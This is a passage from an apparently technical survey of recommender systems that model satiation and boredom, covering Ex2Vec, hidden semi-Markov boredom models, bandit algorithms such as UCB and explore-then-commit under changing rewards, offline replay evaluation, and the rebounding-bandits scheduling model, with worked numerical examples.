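where $d$ is the rate of forgetting, usually 0.5. Each play adds to activation, and its contribution shrinks with time. A song that someone played one, four and nine days ago has an activation of $\ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.33)$, or about 0.61. After another week without a play, this drops to −0.10.

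Activation combines how often and how recently someone played a song, so it predicts quite well what they will play again. But every additional play raises activation, so a recommender that uses it as a measure of interest can't detect when someone has heard a song too often.

### Sensitized and bored listeners

In 2015, Komal Kapoor and colleagues modeled boredom directly. Kapoor's doctoral dissertation on this work describes people as leaving a familiar item when they get bored and returning when their interest recovers. In the group's model, a listener is at any time in one of two hidden states for each item, sensitization or boredom. Sensitization here means a period of high engagement.

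The model estimates the listener's state from the gaps between plays. Suppose gaps average one day in the sensitized state and 20 days in the bored state, follow an exponential distribution in both, and the two states are equally likely beforehand. After a gap of one day, there is an 11% chance that the listener was bored, and after a gap of five days, an 85% chance.

Kapoor used a hidden *semi*-Markov model, which gives each state its own distribution of durations. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state is the same however long the person has been in it. That is a poor fit for boredom, because someone who stopped playing a song a month ago should be closer to wanting it again than someone who stopped yesterday. A later paper, *Modeling the Heterogeneous Duration of User Interest in Time-Dependent Recommendation* (2024), uses the same type of model to track how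 long different interests last. A patent application by Kapoor, Srivastava and Schrater adds a third state, recurrence.

The names of these states are interpretations, because nobody asked the listeners how they felt. A five-day gap could reflect boredom or a camping trip, so the duration of the "bored" state is not a reliable measure of how long satiation lasts. The model may still predict when a listener will come back, which may be enough for scheduling a song.

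### Ex2Vec, step by step

The 2023 Deezer paper combines the memory equation with the inverted U. Its model, Ex2Vec, works in three steps.

Ex2Vec gives every listener $u$ and every song $v$ a position in an abstract space, where the distance between them, $d(u,v)$, represents how unfamiliar the song is to that listener. A very close song can be one the listener already knows too well, whereas a conventional recommender would treat the closest songs as the best matches.

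Second, each listen brings the song closer, and forgetting lets it drift back:

$$d_{u,v}(t) = \max\left(d(u,v) - \lambda_u \sum_{j=1}^{n} (t - t_j + c)^{-0.5},\ 0\right).$$

$\lambda_u$ is how strongly a listen affects this listener, and $c$ limits the effect of a very recent listen. Only the distance to this song changes, so discovering the Rolling Stones doesn't move a listener away from the Beatles.

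Third, the model turns distance into interest with a quadratic curve,

$$I = \alpha\, d_{u,v}(t) + \beta\, d_{u,v}(t)^2 + \gamma + b,$$

where $b$ adjusts for listeners who play most things through and songs that most people play through. A standard S-shaped function then converts $I$ into a probability between 0 and 1. When $\beta$ is negative, interest is highest at a middle distance.

For example, suppose a song starts at a distance of 5, with $\lambda_u = 2$ and $c = 1$ day, and interest at distance $d$ is $6d - d^2$, which peaks at $d = 3$. The listener plays the song on days 0, 5 and 8 and then stops.

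| Day | Distance | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first listen | 5.00 | 5.0 |
| Day 3 | 4.00 | 8.0 |
| Day 8, just after the third listen | 1.33 | 6.2 |
| Day 23, after 15 days of rest | 3.63 | 8.6 |
| A year after the last listen | 4.69 | 6.2 |

The first listen raises interest, and the next two move the song past the distance at which interest peaks. A break moves it back, but after a year the listener has partly forgotten the song, and interest has dropped again. So Ex2Vec, unlike a simple model of satiation and recovery, implies that a break can be too long. If the song had started at a distance of 2, interest would have fallen after the first listen, as it did for classic rock.

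Sguerra and colleagues tested whether the model could predict if someone would listen to a song or skip it each time they were exposed to it. For each listener, they left a few songs out of the training data entirely and tested the predictions on those songs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of listens and the share of skips that a method predicts correctly. Guessing scores about 50%.

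| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ex2Vec | 64.3% |
| Repeat whatever happened at the last exposure | 59.9% |
| SLRC, an earlier model of repeat consumption | 58.2% |
| ACT-R activation | 57.8% |

Ex2Vec did best, but it beat a one-line rule by less than five points, and both earlier approaches did worse than the rule. The result doesn't establish that the quadratic curve is responsible, because Ex2Vec also learns how often each listener finishes songs and how often each song is played in full, while the one-line rule and the activation score don't. A version of Ex2Vec with a straight line instead of the curve would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't include one. The model also doesn't account for similar songs, so hearing ten tracks by one band doesn't change the listener's predicted interest in an eleventh.

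### What a play or a skip means

All of these models infer interest from behaviour, but a skip can have several causes, and a track may play to the end while the phone is in another room. The 2022 and 2023 studies also define a listen differently, so a person who always switches off after a minute counts as a listener in the first and a skipper in the second.

Patterns over time can help distinguish the causes of a skip. If a listener is bored with a song, skips should follow many recent plays, and the listener should return to the song after a break. Someone who dislikes a song should skip it from the beginning. If the song didn't suit the moment, like a ballad during a workout, the skip should have little to do with earlier plays, and the listener may play the song the next day. These causes can't be distinguished from a single skip, and most songs in a listener's history have very few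 plays to compare.

Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, using 11 million interactions from about 40,600 Deezer users. They estimated how likely a user was to listen to a song at the next exposure, given how many times they had already listened to it. This likelihood peaked after about ten listens. That agrees well with the earlier peak at 12 exposures, since 12 exposures at a listening rate of 79% contain between nine and ten listens. However, fewer people reached the higher counts, and those who had tired of a song were the most likely to be missing.

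The time since the last listen also mattered. People were especially likely to keep listening when they replayed a song immediately and when they returned to it about 24 hours later, a pattern that a simple recovery curve would not predict. The immediate replays probably come from people looping a song they love, and the daily peak from routines such as commuting. Neither pattern is a reason for a recommender to play a song twice in a row to someone who hasn't asked for it.

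The researchers then combined both measures, which left little data for some combinations. Their method starts with an assumed 200 listens and 200 skips for each combination and adds the real ones. If only 20 people have played a song 50 times and then gone a month without hearing it, and 16 of them listen to it again, the estimate is 216 out of 420, or 51%, although the actual rate was 80%. The researchers note that their estimates approach 50% where data are thin. On a graph, this shift toward 50% can look like boredom at high play counts.

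Sguerra and colleagues used these estimates to improve recommendations. A common method counts every additional play as further evidence that a person likes a song, but they gave more weight to plays in situations where people usually keep listening. For each user, they held back two songs that the person first played later, and measured what share of these songs appeared in the system's top ten suggestions. On Deezer's data the share rose from 2.39% to 2.47%. On data from the music site Last.fm, their best version reached 3.51%, compared with 3.43% for the best standard method. These gains are small and apply to songs that were new to the user. They suggest that repeat plays contain some information about taste, but the experiment didn't test whether the system can predict when to stop repeating a song.

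### When the recommender writes the record

A recommender also determines much of what people have a chance to play, skip or ignore. *User Fatigue in Online News Recommendation* (2016) found that using information about how users had responded to earlier recommendations improved its results by up to 15%, and by 34% for heavy users. Knowing what someone has already been shown therefore helps predict their behaviour. But fatigue may not explain all of the improvement, because a headline that someone has ignored three times may never have interested them.

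Cai, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Interest Changes*, describe a system for Lofter, a content app from the Chinese company NetEase. They assume that each interest goes through emerging, stable and declining phases. For each item, the system counts how often the user has recently seen, clicked on and interacted with similar items, and charts this activity over time. It sorts the chart into one of ten learned types and uses the type to adjust the rest of the ranking. An interest with a long history but little recent activity can then count for less than a new one with only a few clicks.

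In a live test that lasted more than three weeks, with over a fifth of users in the test group, the click rate rose by 0.38% and time spent by 0.25%. Lofter also showed items from emerging interests 5.11% more often and items from declining interests 4.4% less often.

Those numbers show how a recommendation system can produce data that seem to confirm its own predictions. The click rate per item shown rose by 1.15% for declining interests, perhaps because the system kept only the best items. If these are all relative changes, total clicks on declining interests fell by about 3.3%, since 0.956 × 1.0115 is about 0.967. An analyst who counted clicks would conclude that people were losing interest, although they had become slightly more likely to click on what they saw. If the system learns from those counts, it may show even less of that material.

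Dividing clicks by the number of items shown avoids only the simplest version of this mistake, because the system still chooses which items from a declining interest to show, and when. Showing items at random would help more. Cai and colleagues also tested their model on KuaiRand, a public dataset from a video app that includes randomly shown videos, but they used it only to measure how well the model predicts. A music service could go further by withholding a song from a random subset of its regular listeners, then comparing their response when it returns with that of the other regular listeners. Even a small trial of this kind would give better evidence about recovery than a much larger set of ordinary records.

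### Simulated users

Live tests are slow and can annoy customers, so some researchers now simulate users with language models instead. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, built simulated users who browse a film website. Every action uses some of a 30-point fatigue budget, and uses more when the simulated user finds the current page dull. The user leaves when the budget runs out. In one example, turning a page used 2 points, while watching and rating a film used 10.

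This makes the simulated sessions end at more realistic times, but it can't provide evidence that people tire, because the researchers wrote the tiredness into the program. The program also simulates general tiredness rather than satiation. A fifth horror film tires the simulated user no more than the first, unless the language model happens to rate it as less interesting.

In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) report that simulated users came to rate action and horror films higher after a recommender offered them only those genres, an effect the researchers didn't program so directly. They based the simulated users on the histories of real people and ran them on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. In the experiment, 50 of these users saw four films to a page and rated 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Their ratings of action and horror rose mostly after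 more than 20 pages, and they tended to give lower ratings to genres very different from those two.

Bougie and Watanabe present this as a reproduction of the exposure effect, while calling for more validation on other data. The result resembles what mere exposure would predict for people, but it has a simpler explanation. Each simulated user has a written memory of the films it chose and how it rated them. After 50 pages, the only recent choices in that memory are action and horror films. A language model continuing in character will reasonably infer, as a reader would, that this person likes action and horror. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the mere exposure effect. Neither explanation requires anything like the growing ease or comfort that psychologists think familiarity gives people.

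The paper doesn't describe a comparison group that browsed a normal mixture of films, so the change might also come partly from long sessions. A follow-up experiment could show the simulated users the same pages without keeping a record of their choices. If the effect disappeared, the record was producing it. Another experiment could have real people browse the same restricted selection, and their ratings would show whether the simulation had the direction, size and timing of the change right. Until someone runs that comparison with real people, the result is useful for testing how a recommender performs when users' tastes drift towards what it shows them, but it isn't evidence that real people's tastes drift this way.

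## How algorithms that assume fixed rewards go wrong

The evidence so far leaves the size of these effects uncertain, but if we assume a size, we can work out exactly what a standard algorithm would do. The two examples below use invented numbers and no random noise, so none of the mistakes are due to bad luck.

### A song that goes stale

Suppose a fresh play of song A is worth 10 points to a listener and one of song B is worth 9. Each play adds one unit of staleness to that song, and each unit lowers the value of a play by 2 points. Half of a song's staleness fades before the next round. This is a noise-free version of the satiation model that Leqi and colleagues proposed in 2021.

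If a service plays A every round, a staleness of $s$ becomes $(s+1)/2$ by the next round. Staleness therefore approaches 1, the solution to $s = (s+1)/2$, and the reward from each play approaches $10 - 2 = 8$.

If the service alternates between the songs, each song's staleness halves twice between plays and settles at one third, the solution to $s = (s+1)/4$. Staleness then lowers the reward from each play by two thirds of a point, to 9.33 for A and 8.33 for B, so the average is 8.83.

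| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.25 | 8.13 | 8.06 | 8 |
| A and B in turn | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9.38 | 8.38 | 8.83 |

Playing only the best single song therefore earns less than a mixture that includes a worse one. If B replaces one play in a long run of A, that round earns 9 points instead of 8. A also has a round to recover, so its later plays gain 1 point, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on. In total, the swap adds 3 points.

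If B starts at $b$, strictly alternating A and B averages $(10 + b)/2 - 2/3$, which beats the 8 from playing A alone only when $b$ is above about 7.33. Below that, an occasional B can still help. Replacing one play of A with B changes the reward by $b - 8$ immediately and adds 2 points later, so it raises the total reward as long as $b$ is above 6.

Explore-then-commit, which tries every item a few times and then sticks with the best, does badly here. If it tries the songs in turn, twice each, it records 10 and 9.5 for A and 9 and 8.5 for B. It commits to A and gets a reward of about 8 per round from then on.

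UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average, largely avoids this problem. A's average falls as the algorithm plays it, until B's larger bonus puts B ahead. The first eleven plays are A, B, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, A, B. Repeating A, A, B indefinitely would average 8.81, almost as good as alternating. UCB produces this variety without modeling satiation, because it uses A's falling ratings to refine its estimate of a reward it assumes is fixed.

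### A song that improves

Suppose song C gives a reward of 4 on its first play, then 5, 6 and 7, and 8 on every play from the fifth on. Song D always gives 6. Over 20 rounds, playing only C gives a total reward of $4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 16 \times 8 = 150$, while playing only D gives 120.

| Play of C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Average so far | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.33 |

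With two trials of each song, explore-then-commit compares an average reward of 4.5 for C with 6 for D and never plays C again. Its total reward over 20 rounds is 117, slightly less than if it had never tried C. It would need six trials of each song to choose correctly, although C already gives a higher reward than D on its fourth play.

UCB tries each song once and then prefers D. The bonus for C keeps growing, because $t$ rises while C's play count stays at one. At round 24, after 22 plays of D, the scores are

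$$\text{C: } 4 + \sqrt{2 \ln 24} = 6.521, \qquad \text{D: } 6 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 24}{22}} = 6.538.$$

At round 25 the upper confidence bounds are 6.537 for C and 6.529 for D, so UCB plays C again. The reward is 5, which raises C's average to only 4.5. UCB goes back to D until round 43, when it plays C, receives a reward of 6, and stays with C. By the end of round 45 it has earned 270 points, compared with 350 for playing C throughout.

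Part of this delay comes from the rating scale. The standard bonus suits rewards between 0 and 1 and is small next to ratings out of 10. If we divide all the rewards by 10, UCB returns to C at round 4. The comic-strip experiment used the same bonus with ratings from 1 to 9, so UCB also explored less there than it is designed to.

Dropping C isn't always a mistake. C's running total doesn't catch up with D's until the fifth play, so D is the better choice for a listener who will leave before then. To choose well, the algorithm would have to predict both how C's rewards will change and how long the listener will stay.

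### Averages that mix different states

When enjoyment depends on past exposure, a running average mixes measurements taken when a listener is tired of an item with measurements taken when they are not, and the recommendation schedule determines the proportions.

A listener enjoys two songs equally. Each is worth 10 when fresh, and both follow the same staleness rules. A service plays one song ten times in a row and the other ten times at five-round intervals. The first averages 8.4 and the second 9.94. An algorithm that compares these averages will rank the second song well above the first, treating satiation as dislike. If the service rests the first song for three rounds, its next play is worth 9.75, but its average does not reflect this recovery.

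Average rewards in real data also depend on how a service chooses what to show, even without satiation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, compared normal recommendations on a short-video app with randomly inserted videos, using the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos for both. The average watch ratio, a measure of how much of a video people watch, was 0.336 for normal recommendations and 0.133 for random ones. This difference comes from selection, since a recommender is designed to match videos to the people and moments they suit. The ranking of categories changed much less, and seven of the top ten under random insertion were also in the top ten under normal recommendations.

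### Confidence in an out-of-date estimate

As an algorithm collects more plays of an item, its estimate of the item's average reward becomes more certain and changes more slowly. Suppose a service has played song A 100 times, well spaced, with an average reward of 9.9. It then plays A every round because A has the highest average. Each play soon earns only 8, but it takes more than 90 plays in a row for A's average to fall to 9, the value of a fresh play of B.

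Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, study this kind of delay when rewards change just once. Their example for epsilon-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the highest average reward, has one arm that always gives 0.5 and another that gives 0 and then switches to 1. The second arm's average can't reach 0.5 until the algorithm has played it as many times after the switch as before. Until then, the algorithm plays it only when exploring at random. More exploration shortens the delay but wastes more rounds, and for every exploration rate, there is a problem with a single change on which the algorithm loses at least an eighth of a point per round.

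UCB can also get stuck on the weaker of two songs when both improve. Suppose two songs give no reward for 200 rounds, so UCB plays each 100 times. Then one starts giving a reward of 1 and the other 0.4. Their scores are tied, so UCB might play the weaker song first. That song's average then rises by more than its bonus shrinks, while the better song's average stays at zero because UCB hasn't played it since the change. By Mendelson and Tadmor's argument, UCB will keep playing the weaker song through round 1,000, losing 0.6 points per round. Mendelson and Tadmor chose these cases to be difficult, and the change comes from outside, so the cases show what can happen rather than what usually does. Satiation and sensitization can produce similar out-of-date averages without any outside event.

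### Regret against what?

Regret usually compares a policy with the best single arm. When rewards depend on history, there are two ways to calculate that arm's reward. The first uses the real history and counts the reward the arm would have given in each round. The second uses the history that would have resulted if the service had played that arm from the start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call regret calculated the second way *policy regret*.

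The table applies both versions to our examples over 20 rounds.

| What the service plays | Points earned | Best single song, given the real history | Best single song, played from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every round | 164 | 180 (song B) | 164 (song A) |
| D every round | 120 | 120 (song D) | 150 (song C) |

Each version of regret misses one of the failures. Regret calculated from the real history is zero for a service that always plays D, because C, being unfamiliar, would have scored only 4 points in any given round. Policy regret includes the missing 30 points. But if policy regret compares the service only with playing a single song throughout, it is zero for a service that always plays A, although alternating A and B would have scored 178.

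Arora and colleagues object to the first version of regret because an algorithm can keep it low by making every option equally bad. They say such an algorithm learns to "make its competitors look bad". For a recommender, this could mean annoying a user so much that no recommendation would please them. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also calls the usual measure inadequate when an opponent adapts to the learner.

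Arora and colleagues offer a remedy for cases where rewards depend only on a limited number of recent choices. The algorithm repeats each choice for a batch of rounds, so the response has time to settle, and then learns from the batch's average. With our stale songs, it would learn that A settles at 8 and B at 7. Those values identify the better song if the service must pick one forever, but the test makes the listener sit through long runs of each. Leqi and colleagues (2023) therefore argue that the benchmark should be an adaptive policy instead of the best fixed arm.

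### Testing a new policy on old records

Companies often test a new policy on past data before they let it serve real users. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presents a method called replay, which uses records of articles that a site chose at random. Replay goes through the records in order and checks whether the new policy would have shown the same article the site did. If so, it counts the user's response and adds it to the policy's history; otherwise, it skips the record.

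With $K$ articles, replay keeps about one record in $K$. Li and colleagues found that its estimates agreed well with live tests on Yahoo's front page, and they prove that the estimates are unbiased if the records are independent draws from one fixed distribution. That assumption is reasonable when each record comes from a different visitor. It fails when the records come from one listener whose enjoyment depends on what came before, because the listener also heard the songs in the records that replay discards.

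Suppose a service has long chosen between A and B by coin toss. To test a policy of always playing A, replay uses every recorded play of A. A came up in only half of the earlier rounds, so its staleness averages half a unit, and replay estimates 9 points per play when the policy would actually earn 8.

To test alternation, replay keeps only the first play of each unbroken run of A or B. Each of these plays follows a break, and their average staleness is a quarter of a unit. The replay estimates are therefore 9.5 for A and 8.5 for B, which average 9. The two policies appear tied, although they would actually earn 8 and 8.83.

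Another method, inverse propensity scoring, keeps the whole record and gives more weight to choices that the old system rarely made. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), Netflix evaluates models this way on a small share of traffic, where it randomizes the choice and records the exact probabilities. This removes the bias from the old system's preferences. But weights that correct only the current choice don't correct for the choices that came before it. In the coin-toss record, this method would give 9 for always playing A and 8.5 for playing A in odd rounds and B in even ones, which reverses the true ranking. How much this matters for Netflix depends on how strongly earlier displays affect what its members play.

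Evaluators could instead use only stretches of the record that match the new policy for several rounds in a row. Under our rules, a play from five rounds ago leaves only 1/32 of its staleness, so matching the previous five rounds would be nearly enough. If the recorded songs were chosen at random, about one stretch in 32 would match with two songs, but only one in ten billion with 100 songs.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, suggest that assuming fixed tastes may help explain why offline tests often predict live performance poorly. The coin-toss example shows how this could happen, but other problems, such as selection bias, could cause the same mismatch.

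### Why forgetting old ratings helps only in part

The usual fix for changing rewards is to give old ratings less weight. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyzes two versions of UCB that do this, for settings where rewards change abruptly. Sliding-window UCB uses only ratings from the most recent rounds. Discounted UCB multiplies each rating's weight by a number below 1 after every round.

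Forgetting does help with song C. With a window of 20 rounds, UCB's first trial of C drops out of the window at round 22. The algorithm then has no information about C, so it must play C again. The reward is 5, high enough for UCB to try C once more, and the algorithm stays with C as the rewards climb. That is much sooner than round 43. But the algorithm returned to C because the first trial had dropped out of the window, and it would have done the same for a song that never improved. Once it settles on C, it also has to retry D about every 21 rounds.

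With satiation, recent ratings can be worse evidence than old ones. After ten plays of A in a row, the average of all ten ratings is 8.4, and the average of the last three is 8.01. The recent average better predicts an eleventh play in a row. But if the service stops playing A for three rounds, the next play is worth 9.75, which is closer to the overall average. A's ratings are lowest just before the algorithm switches away from it, and no new ratings arrive while A recovers.

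The window length is also hard to choose. A short window discards evidence needed to distinguish a good item from a slightly worse one, while a long window retains misleading ratings for too long. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that no window length avoids both problems. Even if rewards change at most once in $T$ rounds, sliding-window UCB's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, whereas other algorithms achieve roughly $\sqrt{T}$.

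Even perfect tracking of each song's current reward would not be enough if the algorithm always played the song with the highest one. With A and B, it would settle into the pattern A, A, B and average 8.81, so it would lose very little. With C and D, it would never play C, because a first play of C yields 4 and D yields 6. C's reward would overtake D's only if the service played C while its reward was still lower.

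Windows and discounts suit restless change, which the algorithm doesn't cause and can only track. When the algorithm's own choices cause the change, it has to compare whole sequences of choices. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this by treating a block of consecutive recommendations as a single choice. Its algorithm estimates how each recommendation affects later rewards. After each block, it picks the next one by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward, as UCB does. The proof assumes that the algorithm can always find the best block, although the number of possible blocks grows very quickly with their length.

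### When fixed rewards are close enough

For satiation, the damage depends mostly on how much staleness remains when an item comes round again. If a share $\gamma$ survives each round and the service plays an item every $g$ rounds, its staleness settles at

$$\frac{\gamma^g}{1 - \gamma^g}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a penalty of 2 points per unit of satiation, playing a song every round lowers the reward by 2 points per play. The loss falls to 0.29 points when the song is played every third round, 0.06 every fifth round, and 0.002 every tenth round. A service that rarely repeats anything can safely ignore effects this small.

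Fast recovery has the same result. In a service that always plays A, staleness settles at $c = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Swapping one play for B gains $9 - (10 - 2c)$ immediately and $2c$ later, for a total of $4c - 1$, which is positive only when $\gamma$ is above 0.2. If a fifth or less of the staleness survives each round, always playing A is the best policy, just as the fixed-reward assumption implies. Whether recovery is that fast depends on the time between recommendations. Recovery also limits how much history a model needs. Hwang and colleagues show that when the influence of old choices shrinks by a constant factor each round, ignoring all but the recent ones introduces only a small error.

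A large catalogue makes repeats rarer only if the algorithm recommends widely from it, and algorithms that learn which items do best tend to concentrate on those items. The catalogue may also offer less variety than its size suggests, because a listener who tires of a genre gets little relief from another thousand songs in it.

*Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a change to YouTube's recommendation system that adjusted its predictions of user satisfaction to account for how familiar the content was. Familiar content's share of watch time fell, while total watch time stayed level or rose slightly. This doesn't show that viewers were satiated, since the content that replaced it may simply have been as good.

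The loss from assuming fixed rewards may also be too small to notice in practice. In the comic-strip experiment, UCB and explore-then-commit did no worse on total ratings than rotating through the series.

These conditions make the assumption safe for satiation, but not for items that improve with repetition. If a service plays C once a year and the listener forgets it in between, C will yield a reward of about 4 every time. A fixed reward of 4 then fits the records, which can't show that if the plays had been closer together, the fifth would have yielded 8.

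## Rebounding bandits: scheduling items that tire and recover

Standard algorithms mishandle satiation because they can't represent it. The staleness rules for songs A and B came from *rebounding bandits*, a 2021 model by Leqi and colleagues that represents how satiation builds up and fades. If these rates are known, a service can plan in advance when to rest an item; otherwise, it must learn them from ratings.

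### The model

The model tracks each item separately. For one item, let $u_t$ be 1 if the service plays it in round $t$ and 0 if not. Its satiation $s_t$ and the reward $r_t$ from playing it are

$$s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}) + z_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = b - \lambda s_t.$$

Satiation is exactly zero until the item's first play. The other symbols are:

- $b$, the base reward, which is what a fresh play is worth.
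- $\gamma$, the share of satiation that survives from one round to the next. It can be 0 or more but is always below 1.
- $\lambda$, the number of points that each unit of satiation takes off the reward. It can't be negative.
- $z$, random noise from a normal distribution, which stands for everything else that makes a person more or less tired of the item.

Satiation builds up like the stock in Baucells and Sarin's consumption model, except that here it includes noise and each unit of satiation lowers the reward by the same number of points.

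The parameters $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ have different effects. Song X below has $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 4$, and song Y has $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 1$. Each song eventually loses 4 points if a service plays it nonstop, but X loses them and recovers faster.

| Points lost to satiation | 2nd play in a row | 3rd | 4th | After many plays | After many plays and three rounds' rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
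| Song X | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Song Y | 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.95 | 4 | 2.05 |

Because the equations are linear, the effects of earlier plays of an item add together. Ignoring noise, a play $d$ rounds ago lowers the item's current reward by $\lambda\gamma^d$. The total reward from a schedule is therefore the sum of the base rewards, minus $\lambda\gamma^d$ for every pair of plays of the same item $d$ rounds apart. For song A in the previous section, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, the deduction is 1 point for two plays in consecutive rounds and 0.25 points for two plays three rounds apart. A good schedule favours items with high base rewards but spaces out plays of the same item.

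The model measures time only in rounds, so if a listener closes the app on Friday and returns on Monday, Monday's first song is the next round. A real service would need to let more satiation fade over longer gaps.

### When the best item now is the wrong choice

The greedy policy plays whichever item has the highest expected reward in the current round. Leqi and colleagues use two songs to show that this policy can earn less total reward than another policy. Their example has four rounds, with $\lambda = 1$ for both songs and $\gamma = 0.5$ for song 2. If a fresh play of song 1 gives a reward of 5, a fresh play of song 2 gives 5.875 under their formula.

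| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Song 2: 5.875 | Song 2: 5.375 | Song 2: 5.125 | Song 1: 5 | 21.375 |
| Earlier break | Song 2: 5.875 | Song 2: 5.375 | Song 1: 5 | Song 2: 5.5 | 21.75 |

Greedy scores 0.375 less than the second schedule, which no other order can beat. Both schedules play song 2 three times and song 1 once, so their base rewards are equal. Greedy plays song 2 three times in a row, which lowers its total reward by 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 points. Moving the break one round earlier shrinks that loss to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. Greedy rests song 2 only in the last round, when no later play can benefit.

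In the $T$-round version of the example, song 2's reward when fresh is $(\gamma - \gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ higher than song 1's, just enough for the greedy policy to keep playing song 2 until the last round. The gap between the two schedules is $\gamma - \gamma^{T-1}$, so it never exceeds $\gamma$, however long the session.

This comparison makes greedy look better than it is because it moves only one play. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 for both songs and the session is very long, greedy averages about 5 points per round, while repeating the sequence song 2, song 2, song 1 averages 5.24. Greedy lost very little with songs A and B because A's reward soon fell below that of a fresh B, so greedy switched regularly. Greedy does badly when the favourite, even when most worn out, stays slightly ahead of the alternative.

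### Identical items and rotation

If all items have the same $b$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ and satiation has no noise, the greedy policy is optimal. It plays the items in rotation because, with equal base rewards, the item with the highest immediate reward is the least satiated one, which is always the one that has rested longest.

The greedy policy is optimal here because all that remains is to minimize the penalties that earlier plays of an item impose on later ones. With two identical songs, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, alternating for six rounds lowers total enjoyment by 1.125 points, while playing each song three times in a row lowers it by 2.5.

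The proof works by swapping rounds. Suppose a schedule doesn't always play the least satiated item, and consider the last round in which it plays another. Leqi and colleagues show that in an optimal schedule, the least satiated item would have to come in the next round. Swapping the two rounds then raises the total. If they are the last two rounds, the gain is $\lambda(1-\gamma)$ times the difference in satiation between the two items. If more rounds follow, the two items sometimes also have to be exchanged in the later part of the schedule, but the total still rises.

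A service can follow this rule without knowing $b$, $\gamma$ or $\lambda$, as long as the items share them. The result also offers an explanation for variety seeking, because people in this model would switch between items even if they had no liking for change itself. Marketing researchers have often used such a liking to explain brand switching that price and promotion don't fully account for.

### Planning several rounds at a time

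Real items differ in how soon people can enjoy them again. Leqi and colleagues point out that people can enjoy tacos two days running but need time to recover from a steakhouse. Finding the best schedule is hard because five items and 30 rounds allow about $10^{21}$ schedules. Leqi and colleagues write the problem as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each item in each round, and use the commercial solver Gurobi.

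The paper's *w-lookahead policy* reduces computation by planning $w$ rounds at a time. It finds the best schedule for those rounds given current satiation, plays all of it, and then plans the next $w$. With $w = 1$ this is the greedy policy, and with $w = T$ it is the exact plan. In the four-round example above, $w = 2$ is enough to find the best schedule.

The weakness of lookahead is at the end of each window, where the plan ignores how tired of each item the user will be when the next window starts. Leqi and colleagues prove that the total loss, compared with the best fixed schedule, is at most

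$$\frac{\bar\lambda\,\bar\gamma\,(1-\bar\gamma^{\,T-w})}{(1-\bar\gamma)^2}\left\lceil \frac{T}{w} \right\rceil,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ and $\bar\gamma$ are the largest values among the items and the last factor is the number of windows. Two histories can leave an item's satiation at most $\bar\gamma/(1-\bar\gamma)$ apart. Each unit of that difference costs up to $\bar\lambda$ points in the next round, $\bar\lambda\bar\gamma$ in the one after, and so on, which gives the second factor of $1-\bar\gamma$. If $w$ is about $\sqrt{T}$, the loss grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

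They tested the planner on five invented items. The last column of the table below shows the reward each item would approach if a service played it nonstop.

| Item | $b$ | $\gamma$ | $\lambda$ | Reward after many plays in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | −2.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |

Negative rewards don't cause a problem, because the service must choose an item each round and only differences in reward matter. The service could also include "recommend nothing" as an item with $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$.

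The solver took 1,610 seconds to compute the exact plan for 30 rounds. Every lookahead plan with a window of 1 to 15 took less than 2 seconds, and Leqi and colleagues report that these plans earned about as much. For 100 rounds, the solver hadn't finished after 24 hours. By then it had found a schedule that earned 491.3 points and had proved that no schedule could earn more than 555.3. The lookahead plans took under 40 seconds and again earned similar totals.

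The guarantee is very loose with a window of 15, allowing a loss of about 420 points, almost the entire 491.3. So the evidence that lookahead works well comes from these simulations, not the theorem. Even the simulations leave some doubt at 100 rounds, because the true optimum could be up to 13% above the solver's schedule.

The model's formula also gives the totals for some simpler schedules over the same 100 rounds:

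| Schedule | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Item 5 every round | 240 |
| All five items in rotation | 387 |
| Greedy, with known parameters | 422 |
| Items 5, 3, 5, 2, repeated | 492 |
| Solver's best after 24 hours | 491 |

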